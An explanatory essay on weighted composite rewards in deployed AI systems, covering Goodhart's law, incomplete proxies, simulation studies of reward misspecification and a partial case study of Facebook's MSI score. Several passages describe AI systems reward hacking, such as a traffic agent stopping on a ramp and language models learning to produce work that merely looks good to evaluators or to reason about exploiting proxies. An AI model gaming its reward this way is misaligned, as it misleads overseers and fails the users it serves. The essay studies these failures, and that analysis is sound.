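# Weighted composite rewards in deployed AI systems, and the objectives they lose

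## How several objectives become one number

A composite reward is one number that an operator computes from several measures and uses to train, tune or select an AI system. A company that runs an assistant, a social media feed or a search engine cares about many things, including whether people come back, what each request costs, how fast answers arrive, how often something breaks, and whether anyone comes to harm. It measures some of these, multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the products, and uses an algorithm to search for whatever raises the total. The method is inexpensive and very common. In a well-known failure, the total rises while the service gets worse, because the sum left out something people cared about, weighted it badly, or let a gain on one measure offset a loss on another.

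Operators want one number because choosing requires a ranking. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a search through a space of options for one that scores highly on some function. With several scores, such a search has no direction. If one option is faster and another is cheaper, neither ranks higher until somebody decides how much money the extra speed is worth.

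Teams that launch product changes face the same difficulty. Spotify's guidance on multi-metric decisions describes a test of a new search ranking in which the click-through rate rises by 1.2 percentage points, the delay on slow searches stays the same, and streams that start from a search fall by 0.8%. Spotify advises keeping the measures separate and having the team reason about the conflict. Streams serve as a guardrail metric, a measure that stays outside any total and can block a change if it worsens. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* quotes the opposite advice from Ron Kohavi and colleagues, specialists in online experiments, who favour a single metric because it makes an organisation settle its trade-offs once for many experiments instead of debating them each time. A team can perhaps use either approach, but an algorithm that compares a vast number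 of candidates needs a single score because it can't discuss each conflict.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from numerical feedback. A policy is the rule, often a trained model, by which the system chooses what to do, and a reward is the number it receives for what it did. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that averaging the total reward over the situations a policy meets gives each policy one score, and that these scores rank all possible policies. Changing the reward usually changes the ranking and which policy comes first.

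The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy; operators who want to know what people like, for instance, count clicks. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require a usable metric to change measurably during an experiment, which favours clicks over, say, trust. Engineers know about the gap between proxy and objective. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward that a ranking model optimises from the "north star" metrics its operator ultimately cares about, and warns that nothing guarantees a link between them.

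Turning a list of scores into one number is called scalarization, and the usual way to do it is a weighted sum:

R = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + ... + wk·mk

Here m1 to mk are the measures, w1 to wk are the weights, and a measure the operator wants to keep low gets a minus sign. Live products rank content this way. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds the predicted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the expected playing time, each with its own weight. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest's home feed retrieves around 2,000 candidate items for a request, predicts several kinds of engagement for each, and sorts the items by the weighted sum of the predictions.

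### Weights as exchange rates

Doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. If m1 rises by one unit, m2 can fall by up to w1/w2 units without lowering R. Zhou and colleagues report that Pinterest's production weights were 91.6 for a save and 9.1 for an impression of a related item, so one predicted save counted as much as about ten predicted impressions.

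Changing the weights changes how the product behaves. The same researchers trained a model that picks these two weights afresh for each request, with a single parameter that shifts the emphasis from saves towards impressions. In live tests, one setting of the parameter raised saves by 2.26% and cut impressions by 0.21%. Another raised saves by only 0.66% but raised impressions by 0.30%. Neither result is better on both measures. Options like these can lie together on a Pareto front, the set of options where no change improves one objective without worsening another, and the weights determine which option the system picks.

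The price is also the same at every quantity. In a weighted sum the thousandth failure costs exactly what the first one did, and enough of anything pays for anything else. Knox and colleagues point out that this can simply be the wrong shape: a car trip might count as a success only if the car arrives *and* hits nobody, and no pair of weights on arriving and on not hitting people amounts to that "and". (A limit that holds whatever else improves is a constraint, which is a different device.)

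The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the measure it multiplies. TikTok's formula adds probabilities, which have no unit, to playing time, which has one. If an engineer switches playing time from minutes to seconds and leaves its weight unchanged, watching counts sixty times as much relative to a like. That mistake is easy to spot. Normalisation, which rescales measures to make them comparable, can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose an operator divides session length by a maximum of 60 minutes, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and later raises the maximum to 120. Each minute then counts half as much as before, even though the weights are the same.

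Another common method, standardisation, subtracts the average and divides by the typical spread, so the effective weight on the raw measure becomes the written weight divided by the spread. This gives a large boost to a measure that barely varies, but a measure that does not vary at all drops out. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) fixes its recommender's weights in advance and then standardises the resulting scores over the lists that a given user has seen. If all those lists earn the same score for diversity and novelty, that score does not affect the choice, whatever its written weight.

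A measure's effect on a ranking depends on its weight times how much the measure differs between options, and a table of weights doesn't show those differences. Zhou and colleagues checked how much each prediction contributed to Pinterest's total score. When they set the weight on related impressions to 30, about a third of the weight on saves, related impressions supplied nearly half of the score. Pinterest also retrains its prediction models often but leaves the weights unchanged for long periods, so weights that suited earlier predictions may no longer suit newer ones.

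Designers usually choose these weights surprisingly informally, given how much depends on them. Milli and colleagues found few guidelines for designers. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that when they used fixed weights, they often had to search for new ones. Knox and colleagues asked researchers on self-driving cars how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had written down a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to weigh, for example, a traffic fine against an hour lost in court. One of their proposals is to express everything in money, which would at least let people debate the values. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

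### Goodhart's law

Even with sensible weights, every term in the sum is still a proxy, and proxies tend to fail when someone optimizes for them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart proposed as a law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best source for the remark is now Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his paper on Britain's unhappy experience with a new system of monetary control.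 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause the collapse. It builds on an earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

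The mildest form is regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy score also selects for error. The version of an assistant with the longest sessions in a two-week test probably does interest people, but luck probably also raised its result. Picking that version is still the right choice, but the operator should expect shorter sessions than the test showed.

Extremal failure is worse, because a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, a twenty-minute session with an assistant may reflect interest, while a three-hour session may mean the user is stuck.

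In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so acting on the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score would then produce longer answers that are no better.

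Adversarial failure requires other people or agents with their own aims, who learn what the measure is and manipulate it. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals, given a target for emergency waiting times, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients who were asked said they had been.

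*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for composite rewards, since it matters a great deal whether further optimisation merely yields less than expected or does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make this distinction mathematically. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, which in their main model is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing M higher eventually stops helping G, and strong if it lowers G.

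Which of the two applies depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If ξ follows a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options fades, but extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution), the correlation among the top options turns negative. For such cases, the researchers derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which most product teams would consider very good, the limit is the top 49% of options. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and an optimiser that keeps the best of a million candidates is far more selective than that.

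### An invented assistant, with five terms

The following example is invented, numbers and all. An operator runs an assistant service and tunes it on

R = 0.30·session length − 0.20·cost + 0.20·SLO attainment − 0.15·failure rate − 0.15·safety-incident rate

SLO stands for service-level objective, a numerical target for a service, such as answering 99% of requests within two seconds. Attainment is the share of time the service meets that target. Session length is measured as a fraction of one hour, and cost as a fraction of the maximum budget. The failure rate is the share of requests that fail, and the incident rate is the share of sessions with a safety incident. Every measure therefore runs from 0 to 1. The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to one, with 15% of the weight on safety.

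Two policies are up for selection.

| Measure | Weight | Policy A | Policy B | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.12000 |
| Cost | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.02000 |
| SLO attainment | +0.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.00600 |
| Failure rate | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.00300 |
| Safety-incident rate | −0.15 | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.00045 |
| **Composite reward R** | | **0.202** | **0.351** | **+0.14855** |
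| Users whose problem is solved | none | 80% | 55% | 0 |

B wins easily. It also causes four times as many safety incidents and solves the problems of far fewer users, which may well be why its sessions last twice as long. This is reward hacking: raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective. (Knox and colleagues dislike the term, because it blames the system for correctly optimising a flawed function.)

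The safety row amounts to 1,000 incidents per million sessions for A and 4,000 for B. The 3,000 extra incidents lower B's reward by 0.00045 points, which B could offset by lengthening the average session by 5.4 seconds. Safety has half the weight of session length, but the two policies differ by 0.40 on session length and by 0.003 on incidents, a gap about 133 times smaller. A rare event has a rate close to zero under any policy that anyone would consider, so the rate differs little between policies, and with a modest weight that difference has a negligible effect on the reward.

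For A to win, the weight on incidents would have to exceed 0.149/0.003, or about 50. Few designers would choose a weight that high. If the weights had to add up to one, incidents would take about 98% of the total, and a colleague could reasonably ask whether anything else still counted. But a weight of 50 is less extreme than it looks. Relative to the 0.30 weight on session length, it makes one incident count as much as about 167 full-length sessions. If an incident is something like dangerous medical advice, 167 hours of chat is arguably a small amount to give up to avoid one. At the original weight of 0.15, an incident counted as much as half an hour of chat.

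A car illustrates the general rule. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed trip +1 and a crash −c. Driving then scores higher than staying parked if the car completes more than c trips per crash, so c is the number of safe trips the designer demands per crash. A designer who wants 100,000 has to set the crash score to −100,000. The penalty has to reflect both how bad a crash is and how rare it should be, but people who pick weights by feel tend to think only about how bad it is.

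Knox and colleagues found just this error in published research. They could work out the relevant scores for nine reward functions from papers on self-driving cars. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking place. None of the nine required safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the standard is unfair.)

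Large weights do have drawbacks. A learner that still drives badly and faces an enormous crash penalty may correctly learn that staying still scores best, and then never improve. The same paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. Large weights also amplify noise. In a test of 1,000 sessions, policy A would have one incident on average, and more than a third of such tests would show none. At a weight of 50, each incident shifts R by 0.05, a third of the gap between the policies before safety is counted, so short tests would often rank the two by luck.

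The larger safety weight still leaves the last row of the table out of the sum. A third policy, C, might have A's incident rate and B's figures for everything else, including the 55% of users who get their problem solved. With the safety weight at 50, C scores 0.149 higher than A. The share of solved problems is an unweighted objective, something the designers care about that has no term in the sum, and adjusting the five existing weights cannot add one. A sixth term would need a weight of about 0.6, twice the weight on session length, for A to score higher than C, and the designers would first need a way to measure whether a problem was solved.

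## What a weighted sum leaves out: the theory

When an operator leaves an objective out of a reward, performance on it often gets worse, because the objective competes with the rewarded ones for the same time, money or attention. Economists worked out this mechanism by studying how employers pay people.

### Paying for measured tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The opponents preferred a fixed salary to a bonus based on a few measurable skills.

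The two economists built a model that shows when the opponents are right. One version concerns a contractor who renovates a house and divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can check, and care over details, which the homeowner can't measure. The homeowner pays

wage = α·x + β

where x is the measured punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed fee. An hour of attention costs the contractor the same wherever it goes, and the contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the contractor takes no care at all, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner.

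With any positive bonus, however small, the contractor earns extra money for hours spent on punctuality but not for hours spent on details, so every hour goes into punctuality and the job is worthless. With no bonus, the contractor still works the hours a contractor doesn't mind working, and will divide them however the homeowner asks. The best bonus rate is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

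This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, above all that the two tasks compete for the same hours. It changes if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who has drilled the basics may find creative thinking less work to teach, in which case the same model implies a larger bonus for the basics.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a case closer to reward hacking. An employer values only e1, effort on the main task, but the one available measure is x = e1 + e2, where e2 is effort spent on manipulating the measure. A stronger bonus increases both kinds of effort. At Wells Fargo, managers earned bonuses for selling existing customers more products, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million in profit but cost it $185 million in penalties and severely damaged its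 reputation. Holmström also points out that employers can encourage a task they can't measure by weakening the bonus on a competing task they can measure.

The advice doesn't transfer easily to AI. A fixed wage works because most people do decent work without a bonus, but a policy that starts from random behaviour learns nothing from a constant reward. A language model is arguably closer to the contractor, because it has learned much from human text before it is trained on a reward. Lighter training on the reward should preserve more of what it learned.

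Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put this idea into a formula. They assume that an AI system spreads a limited amount of effort over several qualities of its output as if each had an effective weight:

- λ·r + (1 − λ)·w, if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)·w, if the evaluation misses it

Here w is the quality's true value, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. If effort has diminishing returns, every missed quality gets less effort than it should. The proof is correct, but the result follows mostly from the assumption, because the formula already gives missed qualities the lowest weight relative to their value.

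Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its ratio of effective weight to true weight compares with the other qualities' ratios. Their bolder claim, that designers can predict which qualities will get too much effort by looking for ratios above 1, therefore doesn't hold in general. Suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1, but their effective weights are 1.1, 3 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the first gets about 12% of the effort, when a third would be ideal.

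Wang and Huang also expect the gap to widen as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that anyone checks falls towards zero. This assumes that a constant fraction of the pairs matters, which seems doubtful for an agent that uses only a few of its tools on any one job.

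### When the proxy covers only some attributes

The pay models explain why a neglected task suffers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much worse things can get if an AI system keeps optimising. Their model world has L attributes that people care about, each with a minimum value, and utility U rises with each attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one uses up resources that others need. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy as high as possible.

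If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the process would not have settled.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention and screen space. The designers reward revenue and engagement quality because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper, diversity and well-being start high. The values below are an invented example of such a start.

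| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises during the first half of the process, so a team that evaluated the system early would have good reason to continue. True utility then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this eventually happens in their example whichever two attributes the designers reward.

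Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy this condition. The second is that some omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy leads to utility below u, however low u is. The converse also holds. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy need not end so badly.

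The condition on the floor matters a lot in practice. In the table, diversity and well-being stop at zero and the total drops only from 16 to about 14, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. A feed can't become less diverse than one with nothing but identical posts. Safety can fall much further, so leaving it out is much more dangerous.

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is safe, but the starting point in the table uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100), so with diversity and well-being fixed at 7 the system couldn't improve anything. The robot would also have to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

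A second remedy is to keep changing the reward. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

In the example, an attribute's sensitivity equals 1/(2·s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so rewarding revenue is right. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point revenue is the wrong attribute to reward. If the operator always rewards the most sensitive attributes, utility is certain to rise, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the operator steps in. Without the assumption about waste, the safest course is to switch the robot off immediately.

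Combining the two ideas works best in theory. The operator rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, holds the rest constant, and then chooses again. This leads to the best possible state, which has a utility of 20 in the example.

Every version that updates the reward assumes that the operator can see the whole state, including the well-being that was too hard to measure. Updating may therefore help most with objectives that are too expensive to measure all the time but that the operator can check occasionally. One example could be the share of users whose problem an assistant solved, which the operator could estimate by interviewing a few hundred users every quarter.

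Rewarding a means to the goal can also go wrong. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches the goal earns a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designers add a small reward for an intermediate step, and an agent that stays at that step earns M/20 on average. This is more than it would average by going on to the goal, so the best policy under the proxy reward never reaches the goal. Session length could work like this in an assistant. People have to stay for a while to get help, but if the assistant is rewarded for the time they stay, it loses further reward by solving their problem.

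Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, conclude that a fixed reward based on outcomes tends to become catastrophic when the optimiser is extremely capable. They compare a robot that acts at random, which falls over and is useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal and may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. To make such a reward safe, they argue, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about their preferences. They also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

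The argument depends on whether nearly all the outcomes such an agent could bring about are close to worthless. That seems plausible for their example of a superintelligent coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, but it is less plausible for a system that can only reorder posts.

### Faulty rewards in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first systematic experiments on faulty rewards. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies were of three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right terms with the wrong weights. An "ontological" proxy uses different quantities to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with too narrow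 a scope measures the right thing in only some places, such as speed near one junction.

The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They also increased the size of the neural networks by a factor of about 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
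| Misweighted | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly conceived | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **4** |

Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are the mildest fault, and the table understates the harm they do. One of the three apparently harmless cases is a version of Riverraid with too small a weight on smooth movement. When the researchers varied the length of training instead of the size of the network, the true reward in this version rose at first and then fell.

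The clearest failure was in a traffic simulation, where the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway full of simulated human drivers and its proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Stopping let the many cars on the highway keep their speed, which raised the average, but the stopped car never finished its trip and the average commute became much longer.

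In the COVID simulation, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political cost, so it directly tests what happens when an objective gets no weight. The agents with larger networks imposed restrictions sooner. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward in this test was cost, and at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would prefer what the larger networks did in both simulations, so two of the five failures depend on whose objective counts as the true one.

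Four of the five declines were sudden. The agents behaved acceptably up to some size, then switched to a different strategy, so extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the drop. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, because it stayed positive in most cases of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

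These were small networks in simulators, and large language models seem to fail differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that their performance rarely collapses. Instead, they learn to produce work that looks good to whoever evaluates it. There may also be earlier warning signs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that during training, language models first get better at judging whether their own answers are correct, then at predicting what the proxy will accept, and then at reasoning about how to exploit it. These changes come before the rate of reward hacking rises sharply. When the researchers rewarded the true goal, overt hacking stopped but the underlying ability remained, and hacking returned quickly once they brought back the proxy.

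### Why improvement turns into decline

In both the recommender example and the longer Riverraid runs, the true reward rises and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in that space, and training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward.

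A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let x be the number of problems an assistant solves and y the time people spend chatting with it, in invented units. The designers want to maximize x, but their proxy is x + y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and the assistant's limited capacity requires 2x + y ≤ 3.

Training starts at (0, 0) and raises solved problems and chat equally until it reaches the limit at (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 1. Capacity has run out, but the proxy can still grow because giving up one unit of solved problems frees enough capacity for two units of chat. Training therefore moves along the limit to (0, 3), where the proxy is 3 and the assistant solves no problems.

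The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the first stretch always raises the true reward. The path bends when it reaches a side of the shape, and after a bend it may lower the true reward. The proxy also rises less steeply after each bend, so slow gains late in training are less trustworthy. In the example, the proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by only 0.45 along the limit.

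To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. This figure is a poor guide to real products because the researchers made the proxies by blending randomly drawn pairs of rewards. A product team uses whatever it can measure, and the errors in those measures are unlikely to be random.

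They also derived a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy vector

In the assistant example, the angle is 45 degrees and the vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The first stretch of training passes the threshold but the slide along the limit doesn't, so training stops at (1, 1), the best point on its path.

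The rule can also stop training too early. Suppose the assistant is for people practising a foreign language, and the designers do want long chats. That goal is also 45 degrees from the proxy, so the rule again stops training at (1, 1), where the true reward is 1 instead of the 3 it could have reached. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The designers also need a sound estimate of θ, so they have to know roughly how wrong their proxy is. If they underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

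A simpler pattern holds when an operator selects among finished answers instead of training a policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the operator keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly common conditions the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the possibilities.

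*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Selecting answers with this proxy does no harm, because it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the size of a proxy's error matters less than whether the error is largest among the options that score best.

Because there is only one turning point, an operator who can check true quality at a few values of n can find the best n by a simple search. Khalaf and colleagues built a method that does this. Such a search isn't guaranteed to work for training, because the path can bend again at every new side.

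### Options that no weights select

Suppose that the designers have included every objective and measured each one perfectly. A weighted sum can still pass over the option they want. Take three versions of an assistant, with scores for correctness and clarity:

| Version | Correctness | Clarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unclear | 1 | 0 | w |
| Clear but wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
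| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they can be w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme versions always has a higher weighted sum than the balanced one. But neither extreme is better than the balanced version on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front.

On a graph of correctness against clarity, the balanced version lies below the straight line joining the two extremes, in a dent in the front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours the options in such a dent. A balanced version that scored 0.6 on both would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

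This can mislead an operator who tunes the weights by trial and error. As w passes 0.5, the system jumps directly from correct but unclear answers to clear but wrong ones, so the operator could reasonably conclude that no compromise exists.

One reply is to mix the extremes by giving half the users the correct but unclear version and half the other. The average scores are then 0.5 and 0.5, both higher than the balanced version's. The geometry of Karwowski and colleagues gives a general reason. Because a policy can choose at random, the set of frequencies that policies can achieve is convex, and so is the set of average scores. But maximizing the weighted sum doesn't single out the mixture, because at w = 0.5 the two extremes and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and at any other weight one extreme scores highest.

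More seriously, no user receives the average. Half get correct answers they can't understand, and the other half get clear answers that are wrong. If an answer's usefulness is the lower of its correctness and clarity scores, it is 0 for every user of the mixture and 0.4 for every user of the balanced version.

For some objectives, only the average matters. An operator who sends half of all requests to an expensive model and half to a cheap one pays the average of the two prices per request, and the price of any single request is unimportant. Mixing therefore works well for costs and other totals, but poorly for anything that each person experiences separately.

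### One number or several

A larger debate is whether rewards should be single numbers at all. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving one goal, maximising a scalar (single-number) reward. In passages that Vamplew and colleagues quote, Silver and colleagues write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover such cases too.

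Vamplew and colleagues reply that the reward should be a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. They argue that the vector is the general case, because a single number is a list of length one. They also point to animals, which have separate drives for eating, drinking, avoiding pain and seeking company. An animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues doubt that one signal could handle both.

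The biological evidence shows that evolution produced animals with many drives, but not that intelligence requires them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution itself selects only for reproduction, so a defender of scalar reward could say that a process with a single criterion built all those drives.

Their criticism of weighted sums is sound, but the three-option example doesn't rule out other ways of computing a scalar reward. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores, the three versions of the assistant get 0, 0 and 0.4, and the balanced one wins. Adding the square roots of the scores also works, giving 1, 1 and about 1.26. Silver and colleagues seem to allow for this when they mention risk-averse utilities, which are curved in much the same way as the square root.

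Curved rewards have problems too. Taking the smaller score ignores any improvement in the larger one, so an assistant with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 does no better than one with 0.4 and 0.4. The designers also have to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging across users. For the half-and-half mixture, the smaller score is 0 for every user, so its average is 0. If the designers average first, the smaller score is 0.5, and the mixture beats the balanced version. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards step by step, which suits a formula that applies to one answer or one session. A formula for a month's totals doesn't break down neatly into rewards for single steps.

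A vector only postpones this decision. To act, a system has to prefer one option to another, so somebody must still supply a rule for comparing lists of scores. That rule could usually be written as a formula for a single number, though one exception is strict priority, where no amount of one objective makes up for any loss of another. In that sense, Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar is usually enough, provided the designers know the correct formula in advance.

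Designers seldom know in advance which trade-off they will want, and this is the best argument for keeping the scores separate. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn about several possible trade-offs at once and can change their behaviour almost immediately when priorities change, whereas an agent trained only on the total has to learn again. Separate scores also make harm easier to notice. In the invented example of an assistant with a five-term reward, anyone who looked at the incident rate alone would have seen immediately what was wrong with policy B.

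Neither approach helps with an objective that nobody measures. Like the weighted sum, a vector of that assistant's five measures omits the share of users whose problem is solved, and an agent that optimises the vector has the same incentive to let that share fall.

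## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed by a composite reward called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A post scored points for the likes, emoji reactions, comments and shares that Facebook's models predicted it would get. The score had no term for whether the post was accurate or the comments were civil. Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The extracts that journalists published show a lot about what staff believed but seldom include effect sizes.

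### Why Facebook changed the feed

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years. Facebook's data scientists never found out why, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem. The company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

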